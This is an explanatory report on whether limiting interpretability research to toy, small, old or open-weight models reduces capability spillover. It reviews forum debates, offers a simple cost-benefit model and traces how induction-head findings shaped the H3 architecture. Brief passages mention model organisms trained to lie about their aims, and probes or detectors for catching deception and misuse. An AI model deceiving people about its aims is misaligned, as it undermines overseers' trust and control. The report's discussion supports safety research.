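# Restricting interpretability research to small, toy or open-weight models to limit capability spillover

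## What the restriction is and what it is meant to prevent

Interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. Adjustable values, called parameters or weights, set how strongly each unit affects the next. A modern language model has billions of these values, and developers design a training process to adjust them rather than writing them by hand. They end up with a working system but don't know how it works. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often because they hope to catch dangerous behaviour that external testing would miss.

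Some interpretability researchers worry that their findings also help other people build more powerful AI systems. This unintended effect of safety research is called capability spillover, or a capabilities externality. One proposed safeguard is for researchers to avoid frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and study only tiny networks of their own or small, older or freely downloadable models. They could still publish everything they found, in the hope that findings about weak models would do little to help anyone build stronger ones.

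### What interpretability researchers do

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the field's work as reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

One successful result comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to do such sums. In 2023 they worked out the method it had learned, which no one had designed and few people would have guessed. On a clock with p hours, the network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p, for a handful of whole numbers k. It combines the values for two inputs a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin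 y and its counterpart for sines. It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out more sharply.

In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Researchers have therefore built tools that work on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text.

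A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from those activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can try to label these features. One might respond to fraudulent emails and another to legal language.

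A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) illustrates this kind of intervention with a model that would normally say it has no preferences when asked about them. When researchers switched on a set of "pirate" features, the model answered that it liked plundering for treasure.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known such component is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token (a word or part of one) earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

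Researchers also train models to show an unwanted behaviour, such as lying about their aims, so that they can study the behaviour and test their tools on it. Such a model is called a model organism.

### How understanding could turn into capability

Understanding a model's internals could help a developer build better models, though this isn't obvious. AI companies have made enormous progress without that understanding, and Sharkey and colleagues note that it isn't necessary for AI capabilities. But they also define understanding a network partly by what a person can do with it, and give "improved network design" as an example. Their goals for the field include better training and more efficient running of models, as well as monitoring for dangerous behaviour. An engineer who knows which components contribute to a model's performance could remove those that do nothing, or build the useful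 ones in from the start.

Help of this kind can reach a developer by three routes. The most straightforward is a direct insight, a finding that is itself an improvement or nearly one. Suppose someone worked out exactly how superposition operates in transformers. The explanation might show how to store the same features with far less computation, and a company could use that in its next model. This sort of discovery worries people most because it would also be valuable to safety researchers.

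A finding can also motivate new capability work by showing developers where to look, even if it contains no improvement itself. The standard example is the discovery of induction heads, which two papers on making models more capable had cited as a core motivation by early 2023. In such cases, later engineers make the improvement, and it is hard to say how much the earlier finding contributed.

The last way interpretability research can spill over into capabilities is by producing tools that speed up development. A company fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) normally has to run many tests to see whether the training has worked. If an interpretability tool could reliably show whether the model had learned the intended concept, the company could drop a failing attempt early and start another. The tool could help in this way even if the researchers who built it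 had discovered nothing about how to design a network.

Restricting which models researchers study would limit some of these routes more than others. A detailed map of one old model's components may not help anyone train a new one. But researchers can discover a general principle in a toy model, and developers can then apply it to any model. A software tool written for a small model may need a lot of engineering, or hardly any, before it runs on a large one.

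### Four restrictions, often treated as one

People who recommend "small, open models" are usually running together four rules that have different effects.

A toy-models-only rule limits researchers to very small networks that they train themselves, often on an artificial task such as clock arithmetic. These networks are appealing largely because they have no practical use.

A rule that restricts interpretability research to small models sets a maximum number of parameters. It allows research on real language models below that limit, including new ones, but there is no agreed limit.

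Another version of the restriction allows research only on models above a minimum age. Its supporters reason that developers have moved on to newer models, so an explanation of an old one tells them little they can still use. Unless the rule names particular models, the number it permits grows every year.

A rule allowing research only on open-weight models restricts by access, because an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever its size. The rule would barely restrict researchers outside the AI companies, whose methods need the weights anyway. Customers use closed models over the internet and normally receive text but can't see the activations. The rule would mainly restrict the companies' own staff, who can examine the internals of models that nobody else can.

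The table applies the four rules to some well-known models. The cut-offs for "small" and "old" are only illustrations.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Toy | Small (up to 30 billion) | Old (before 2024) | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-arithmetic transformer | 2023 | under 1 million | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | no | yes | yes | yes |
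| GPT-3 | 2020 | up to 175 billion | no | not the largest | yes | no |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 270 million to 27 billion | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | no | no | no | yes |

The rules are easy to confuse, probably because GPT-2 and Pythia satisfy all of them except the toy-model rule. A researcher who works on GPT-2 follows three rules at once and doesn't have to say which one matters.

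### The usual subjects: GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full version out of concern that people would misuse it, for example to generate fake news. It then released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, was large for its time and came out on 5 November 2019 with its code and weights, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI described a survey by partners at Cornell University that gave the concern some support. People rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version with 355 million parameters. GPT-2 is now a standard practice subject. It runs on a laptop, every laboratory has the same copy, and researchers can build on many earlier findings.

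Pythia is a family of models built for research, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, published it in April 2023 and trained the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. *Pythia* (2023) stresses that the models share a consistent architecture and received their training data in the same order, which makes them well suited to studying the effects of size. If a researcher finds a circuit in a small Pythia model but not in a large one, a difference in the training text is an unlikely explanation. EleutherAI also released copies of the models saved at many points during training, so researchers can watch a component form.

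The Gemma models come from Google DeepMind, which publishes the weights but not the training text. Interpretability researchers use them largely because the company also releases tools for studying them. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, provided sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained tools with more than a trillion parameters in total, which few universities could do. The company included models of up to 27 billion parameters because it believes some behaviours emerge only in larger models.

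Google also continues to add new models to the Gemma family. Google DeepMind released a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters in April 2026. A rule that treats "Gemma" as a safe category therefore covers any model Google later releases under that name.

### Open no longer means weak

Researchers can no longer assume that an open-weight model is well behind the frontier, as was reasonable when Pythia came out. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's site, Kimi. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reported that the largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 is about 1,800 times the size of the largest GPT-2. Anyone may download it, but few can do much with it. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, far more than the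 memory of any home computer, and an interpretability project would also have to store activations.

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open release's score on an index that combines many tests and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December, when it still led the open models, the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, using its own index.

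These figures may slightly understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Closed developers also have unreleased models, which outside comparisons cannot include. The gap may widen as well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter American controls on chips and on copying from closed models could increase it to nine months. Still, even ten months is much shorter than the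 seven years since the full release of GPT-2.

An "open weights only" rule now permits work on systems close to the frontier, unlike a "GPT-2 only" rule. A size limit has also become less restrictive, though this is less obvious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. A researcher who stays under 30 billion parameters may therefore be studying a model roughly as capable as the previous year's best.

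How much protection any of these rules gives depends on transfer, meaning how well a finding or method from one model applies to another, usually larger, model. A finding that holds only for GPT-2 won't help a company improve its next model or help anyone make that model safe. Some researchers suspect that the more useful a finding is for one of these purposes, the more useful it always is for the other. If they are wrong, studying some models may help safety researchers a good deal and developers only a little. The question for each rule is therefore whether it hinders the people building stronger systems more than it hinders the people trying to make those systems safe.

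## The arguments for restricting, and the transfer objection

Much of the early argument about capability spillover from interpretability took place in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers post and discuss essays. Few participants proposed a rule about which models to study. The reasoning for such a rule appears mainly in what they wrote about particular projects, and several used Neel Nanda's clock-arithmetic network as their example.

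### The case for working far from the frontier

Nanda's network showed a puzzling behaviour called grokking. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen, then suddenly began to get new sums right late in training. Nanda worked out what had changed inside the network. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) suggested that this explanation might eventually lead to more capable models. He used the study to show that even good work can carry some risk, but he thought that Nanda had been right to publish and that interpretability generally did much more for safety than for capabilities.

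Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least. It studied toy models and puzzles in how networks learn, which he considered far from the most advanced systems. If it did help capabilities, he expected it to do so indirectly. It might add to a general science of deep learning that later gave someone an idea for a better model, or it might draw people into interpretability, some of whom would make discoveries useful to developers. He thought these effects were extremely hard to predict, and that the study's safety benefits strongly outweighed them.

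Hobbhahn thought grokking might be a key to understanding how networks generalise quickly. He imagined that other people could cause harm by building on Nanda's explanation to train networks that learn faster. He stressed that he still expected the study to help alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, much more than capabilities.

The two men agreed about whether to publish, but Hobbhahn's reply exposes a gap in the argument from distance. Although clock arithmetic is far from anything a company sells, grokking is a fact about training, so findings about it could be relevant to every developer, since they all train networks.

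Nanda rated the safety benefits of his study as minor to moderate and said it was definitely not the interpretability work he considered most relevant to reducing catastrophic risk. The study was far from the frontier, which made him relaxed about its effect on capabilities but probably also limited its value for safety.

Shovelain and Mckernon (2023) argued more generally, in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, that in-depth research on one model is less likely to apply to others and so less likely to help developers. They too cited Nanda's clock-arithmetic study, though they warned that better general techniques can have uses nobody foresaw. Their reasoning is most convincing for findings about a particular model's faults. If researchers discover that a model handles legal questions badly because its training data contained too few of them, they have found a way to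 repair that model but not a better way to build all models.

Another argument for caution, made by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, is that researchers can't take back an idea once it is on the internet. They also expected a few discoveries to account for most of the effects, good and bad. Someone who has published five minor findings without causing harm therefore can't assume that a major one will be harmless too. This is a reason to set a rule in advance, since a researcher who has just made an exciting discovery will find it hard to judge it calmly.

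But a limit on model size may not prevent the discoveries that matter most. Hobbhahn and Chan's example of a major discovery was a breakthrough on superposition, which might cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. Researchers could make such a breakthrough on a toy model. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the danger would depend on the form it took. A technique for separating overlapping features would be less likely to help developers than a fundamental insight into how transformers store them, even if both came from the same toy model.

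### The transfer objection

Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that interpretability's effect on capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Better tools give better insights into networks, which both safety researchers and developers can use. Interpretability had led to very few capability gains at the time, but they did not find this especially reassuring, because the field might have been too far behind the best models to be useful to anyone.

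Their claim was about the quality of the tools, and the transfer objection extends it to the choice of model. If findings about weak models are as useless to safety teams as to developers, the restriction reduces capability spillover only by making the research less useful in general.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who contributed a statement to the same post, had a similar view. He thought that to align models properly and detect deception, researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He thought developers had found current designs mostly through guesswork, and he saw little sign that those designs were close to the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

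Bushnaq's example creates a further problem for the restriction. Only the toy-model rule forbids research on GPT-2. If he is right, a researcher who fully understood GPT-2 would learn something dangerous without breaking the other three rules. Under those three rules, the restriction would seem to work only until researchers understood the model.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected the theory of neural networks to be like quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part that helps people build reactors and a part that helps them build bombs. Some insights might help safety a bit more than capabilities, or the reverse, but researchers would often find out which only years after publication. This worry is separate from proportionality, because even if some small-model research is much better for safety than for capabilities, researchers may not be able to identify it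 beforehand.

Nicholas Kross reached a bleaker conclusion in a May 2023 essay, which Shovelain and Mckernon recommended. He imagined a sealed laboratory that works only on interpretability, where staff can read everyone else's research but can't release their own. He concluded that whether someone working there would speed up capability research depended on which models the laboratory studied. Toy-model research could be useless, because toy models are easy to interpret. Research on large models could make existing systems more dangerous, and research on the newest ones would itself speed up capability progress.

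Kross then considered whether the laboratory should share its results. If it released nothing, no other developer could use its work to make models safer. If it shared its results with a few leading companies, those companies would probably use them to make their models more capable, and if it published everything, every other company could do the same.

This is too pessimistic in places. Toy models aren't always easy to interpret, as the strange method inside Nanda's network shows, though being hard to explain doesn't make the explanation useful. Kross also passed over models such as Pythia and Gemma, which are neither toys nor at the frontier, and which most supporters of a restriction have in mind. He admitted that a well-run organisation might avoid all the problems he described. He judged a project's danger more by whether it helped people control a model than by the model's size. He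 worried most about research that gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without giving people a way to change it.

### A simple model of the choice

The transfer objection is easier to assess with some algebra. The following model is this report's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an interpretability project on a frontier model would produce a safety benefit S and a capability harm C, measured in the same units, at a cost of k. If researchers do the project on a weaker model instead, a share a of the safety benefit and a share b of the capability harm will transfer to frontier systems. The value of the project is then:

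Value = a×S − b×C − k

For frontier work, a and b are both 1. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

Under strict proportionality, every project's capability harm is the same multiple of its safety benefit. A restriction that leaves 30% of the benefit therefore also leaves 30% of the harm, so a and b are equal. If t is this common share, the restricted project is worth t×(S − C) − k.

If S is greater than C, the restricted project is worth less than frontier work, which is worth S − C − k, because t is less than 1. If S is no greater than C, the restricted project is worth −k at best, and doing nothing is better. So when a and b are equal and both kinds of work cost the same, restriction is never the best choice. Frontier work is best if S exceeds C by more than k, and otherwise researchers do at least as well by doing nothing.

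The table uses S = 10, C = 8 and k = 1.

| Project | a | b | Safety benefit | Capability harm | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker model, equal transfer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Weaker model, safety transfers better | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.6 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Weaker model, capability transfers better | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.8 | 1 | −3.8 |

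If the safety benefit and the harm transfer equally, the restriction turns a mildly worthwhile project into a waste of effort. If 60% of the benefit but only 20% of the harm transfers, the restriction more than triples the project's value. If those percentages are reversed, it does real damage.

For restricted work to beat frontier work at the same cost, the harm it avoids must exceed the benefit it gives up, or (1 − b)×C > (1 − a)×S, where a is the share of the benefit S that restricted work keeps and b is the share of the harm C that it still causes. Restricted work can fail this test even when a is slightly larger than b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the restricted project is worth 0.8, which is still less than frontier work.

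The result also depends heavily on C. If C were 2 instead of 8, even a restriction that stopped all spillover would avoid only 2 units of harm, so it would have to preserve more than 80% of the safety benefit to be worthwhile. If C were 12, frontier work would be worth −3, while a restricted project with a at 0.6 and b at 0.2 would be worth 2.6. People who expect frontier interpretability to cause little spillover therefore have little reason to restrict it, whatever they think about transfer.

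All this assumes that someone can estimate S and C before the research begins. Richard Ngo doubted that people can do this for novel science. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), he argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He was defending interpretability against the charge that nobody had shown how it would help, but if its benefits are that hard to foresee, its harms are too.

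An older model, from Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 paper *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, gives a similar result in a different way. They imagined a race between general research, which would lead to an AI that could do all the intellectual work a human can, and friendliness research, which would make such an AI friendly to humans. They defined a project's leakage ratio as the units of general research it produces for each unit of friendliness research. In one of their examples, the world still needed 200 units of general research and 2,000 units of friendliness research, so a project was worthwhile only if its ratio was below 0.1. A rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 failed even though it produced some friendliness research, while a mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 passed.

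Gooen and Shovelain's standard is much stricter than requiring S to exceed C. But if a and b are equal, moving a project to a weaker model doesn't change its leakage ratio, so the move can't make a bad project good, and it reduces the benefit of a good one.

Small models may still be the right choice if they are cheaper, even when a and b are equal. Suppose a small-model project costs 0.1 instead of 1, and the shares a and b are both 0.3. The small project is worth 0.5, half as much as the frontier project. But the budget for one frontier project would pay for ten small ones, which are worth 5 altogether if their effects add up.

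The small projects also cause 24 units of capability harm, three times as much as the frontier project. They do better in this comparison because researchers can do more of them, but doing more of them also increases spillover. A university group that uses GPT-2 because it runs on a laptop may be making a sensible decision, but it would be a mistake to count the saving in compute as a reduction in risk.

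### What could make safety and capability transfer differ

One possible reason is that methods can transfer even when findings don't. Hobbhahn argued for this by analogy with vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses. Scientists can develop such a vaccine without first creating a more dangerous virus. He thought that interpretability tools, similarly, usually work on networks at every level of capability, so researchers can develop them without building a more powerful system. Ideas can also transfer between types of network. Researchers developed the idea of circuits on image networks and later applied it to language models.

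Hobbhahn also thought that safety researchers could use a good interpretability tool sooner than developers trying to make models more capable. If the tool showed that a model was dangerous, people could act immediately, for example by switching the model off. Developers would still have to invent an improvement.

Probes are probably the best example. A probe that detects harmful requests in a small Gemma model won't normally work on another company's model, whose activations mean different things. But the other company can use the same method to train a new probe, by collecting examples of harmful and harmless requests and recording its own model's activations on them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda described probes as a simple, old technique that takes little enough compute to use every time someone runs a model. Such a monitor helps a company catch misuse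 but does little to help it train a better model. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise considered probing less risky than foundational insights, and thought that finding another circuit carried very little risk.

But not all general tools have such a clear advantage. Developers can use a tool that explains why a model made a dangerous mistake to find out why it made an ordinary one. Hobbhahn's reasons also mostly apply to interpretability on any model, so in suggesting that S is larger than C, they strengthen the case for frontier work too. Defenders of a restriction would have to show that moving to a small model preserves the useful method while removing whatever would have helped developers.

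Another reason to expect a difference is that the best models are hard to improve. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that people who aren't trying to make training more efficient are unlikely to do so by accident, because many others are already trying. A new training trick has to beat a procedure that skilled engineers have spent years adjusting, and a small improvement in a toy network may disappear in that comparison. A tool for detecting deception may have no serious competitor, so even a mediocre one could be useful. If so, b would be lower than a.

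Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, gave a related reason for optimism in his statement for the same post. He noted that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them worse at their tasks. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable or efficient.

That was in April 2023, and the position looks harder to defend now. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University website, attributes numerous fundamental improvements to long study of attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate words to one another. Much of this study was informal, which may be why people don't always count it as interpretability. In February 2026 the company Goodfire described a programme to guide training by understanding what a model is learning, and gave forthcoming work on reducing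 hallucinations as a very early example. Fewer hallucinations would make a model both safer and more useful, so it is hard to count this work as only a safety benefit or only a capability gain.

Developers may also become more interested in interpretability as experiments get more expensive. A commenter on Soares (2023), *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, recalled a conversation about this rising cost. Developers have made much of their progress by changing a design and seeing whether it performs better, but each attempt costs more as models grow. Engineers may therefore turn to interpretability for ideas about what to try, even though they mostly ignored it in the past.

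One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing interpretability findings was bound to help interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Each new result would help the small field much more than the large one.

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner (2023) estimated the size of the crowd working on the same problem as a given safety researcher. He started with rough figures of 300,000 AI workers and 300 people working on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, but most AI workers aren't working on that researcher's problem. His example was robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when it receives unusual inputs. He counted about 50 papers on it at a major conference in 2022, so one more good paper would be about a fiftieth of that field's output.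 Many of those papers were about present-day products, whereas safety researchers choose problems they expect to matter for very powerful AI. After allowing for this, he guessed that the effective crowd was about ten.

Steiner's figure of ten is a guess, but he was right that the total number of AI workers is the wrong comparison. A larger workforce can add to the harm as well as dilute it, because more people are available to turn a finding into a product. The size of the workforce also doesn't explain why b should be lower than a on small models in particular. If developers would have made a discovery anyway, frontier interpretability also causes less harm, which reduces C and makes a restriction less necessary. A frontier project that safety researchers give up may still go ahead without them, and Shovelain and Mckernon noted that companies left to do commercially valuable research might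 do it less cautiously and publicise it more recklessly.

Finally, a restriction could preserve most of the safety benefit of interpretability research, because a frontier developer can test published ideas privately on its own models. Outside researchers could develop a deception detector on Pythia and publish it, and the company's safety staff could then check whether it worked on the latest model without telling competitors.

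The company's capability staff can do the same with anything that looks useful to them, and their job may be easier because they can measure whether a new training method improves a model's test scores. The safety staff may not know how often their model deceives people, so they can't easily tell whether the detector is missing cases. This would make b higher than a, as in the last row of the table. Testing inside the company also doesn't count as containment by Gooen and Shovelain's definition. In their model, general research does harm when it reaches the group that eventually builds the advanced AI, and a frontier developer might well be that group.

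The difficulty of checking results may also explain why Nanda's priorities have changed since the grokking study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards work that it could validate on current models. He did not present the change as an answer to the spillover question, but it suggests that safety researchers learn less from a small model when they cannot test the result on a newer one.

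### Researchers who would answer the worry differently

One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, identified only as Richard, thought the whole discussion was a distraction. He considered it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He suspected that people objected because they wanted to follow a moral rule and had not weighed the consequences. Even if they wanted such a rule, he thought other questions, such as how the safety community should deal with AI companies, were much more important. In terms of the model above, he was saying that C is too small to bother with.

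Nanda's statement for the same post was more worried about spillover but came to a similar conclusion. He accepted that if researchers ever really understood models, that would probably help both safety and capabilities, and that the two would be fairly closely correlated. He still expected interpretability to be far better on balance than most capability research. He wanted a large field that included academics who were enthusiastic about capabilities, and he thought it was unrealistic to demand that research do no harm at all. He considered understanding superposition, for example, well worth the spillover into capabilities.

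Nanda did worry about research that would help developers directly, and suggested asking whether a result would do so without improving anyone's understanding of models. He also said he would be sad if the field's highest-status work consisted of making models perform better. But he thought it was too difficult and paralysing to keep track of indirect effects, such as someone building on a fundamental insight years later. He told newcomers in particular to worry much less. This position is compatible with the transfer objection. If a and b are roughly equal and S is much larger than C, frontier work is the sensible choice.

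Casper questioned whether interpretability was a useful category, since different kinds of interpretability research have very different effects. He also thought that basic machine learning research posed many of the same risks. In his view, interpretability generally reduces performance, but tools for editing models are an exception. Someone following his advice would look at what a project was meant to produce before asking how large the model was. An editing tool developed on a small model could be a greater concern than a performance-reducing technique tested on a large one. He also thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it.

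Casper pointed out that interpretability wasn't the most important case. Safety researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and at the time companies were using it to turn language models into popular products. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, another post from April 2023, criticises the method for doing much more for the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product than for the kind that would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone. A project's S in the value model may therefore be large by one definition of safety and small by another.

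Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took spillover more seriously than Nanda did but preferred a different remedy. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected researchers to come across serious capability improvements first. He thought they would need to start working privately before they found those improvements. He proposed a network of people across organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier.

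Soares's proposal tries to limit capability spillover by restricting who reads the research instead of which models it studies. Members of the network could study the most capable systems available to them, so they wouldn't have to rely on findings from GPT-2 transferring to larger models. If they kept their promise of secrecy, outside developers would learn nothing. Kross's sealed laboratory shows the weakness of this approach, because the findings do the most good inside the companies that build frontier models, and those companies are also best able to use them to advance capabilities.

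Secrecy would also have drawbacks, as Soares acknowledged. A commenter on his post argued that people who accept closure too readily think of interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter compared it with cars and software libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small improvements. A widely used interpretability package might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years, but the commenter would accept that if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

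As a compromise, Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish low-risk ones widely. That works best for researchers who already know whom to trust. One commenter who favoured secrecy mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group, and admitted having no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations. A small-model rule would at least let them publish, get feedback and find collaborators, which is its main practical advantage over secrecy.

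## Cases in which capability researchers used interpretability findings from small models

Researchers usually cite the source of an idea they borrow, so published papers offer some evidence of whether interpretability findings from small models have helped people build more capable ones. A citation alone is weak evidence, because people also cite work out of courtesy or to show they know the field. Borrowing is worrying if the researchers say the finding shaped their design, they probably wouldn't have had the idea soon without it, and the improvement also appeared in larger models.

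The discovery of induction heads is the best-documented case. By early 2023, two capability papers had cited it as a core motivation. They proposed H3 and Hyena, replacements for attention that use less compute.

### How an induction head works

Attention works through many small components called heads. At each position in a text, a head scores the current token and all the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies in information from each token according to its weight. Heads are arranged in layers, and later heads can use the output of heads in earlier layers.

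*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" recurs. Suppose the model splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". A head in an early layer copies into each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "leys" records that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares it with these records, finds the match at "leys", and makes "leys" a more likely next token. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model has learned a procedure rather than a list of phrases. The procedure can also make predictions worse. Models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice.

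Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first reported induction heads in December 2021, after finding them in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Induction heads can't form in an ordinary one-layer model, because one head has to use another's output. Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training. In every size of model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a short window early in training, just as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. When the team removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. The researchers acknowledged that they had only correlations for large models.

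They also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that heads use to score it. In the altered models, a head's key for position j became

σ(α)×k(j) + (1 − σ(α))×k(j−1)

where k(j) is the token's own key, k(j−1) is the key of the token before it, and σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. Every position now carried some information about its predecessor without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change learned to use context in a way that ordinary one-layer models never did. The purpose was to check an explanation, but the team had also found a small design change that made a small model more capable.

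### How H3 turned the mechanism into a test

Attention gets expensive on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary, called the state, and updating it with each new token:

x(i) = A×x(i−1) + B×u(i)
y(i) = C×x(i) + D×u(i)

Here u is the input, x is the state, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language. This might have been because attention could do something these models couldn't, or because engineers had spent years improving transformers.

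In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated the gap with two artificial tasks that the Anthropic team had linked to in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears within a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". The table gives the scores of two-layer models on these tasks and the perplexity of 12-layer models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space designs, and H3 was the new one.

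| Layer type | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token, and they couldn't compare tokens across the sequence. The H3 layer supplies both. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, and it combines them as follows:

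output = Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, and "shift" and "diagonal" are two state-space models. The shift model moves the keys along by one place, so each token's value is multiplied by the key of the token before it. Suppose a text contains "a 3" and later ends in "a". When the layer reaches "3", the shifted key shows that "a" came just before, and the multiplication passes the value 3 to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the layer uses its query to retrieve the stored 3.

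This is more or less an induction head built from operations that take less compute. The shifted key also resembles the altered key in the Anthropic experiment, though the resemblance doesn't show that the layer's design came from it. Fu and colleagues said the layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention.

The pure H3 model's perplexity was within 0.4 points of the transformer's. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest had a perplexity of 19.6, one point lower than the transformer's. The team then trained hybrids with 125 million, 355 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

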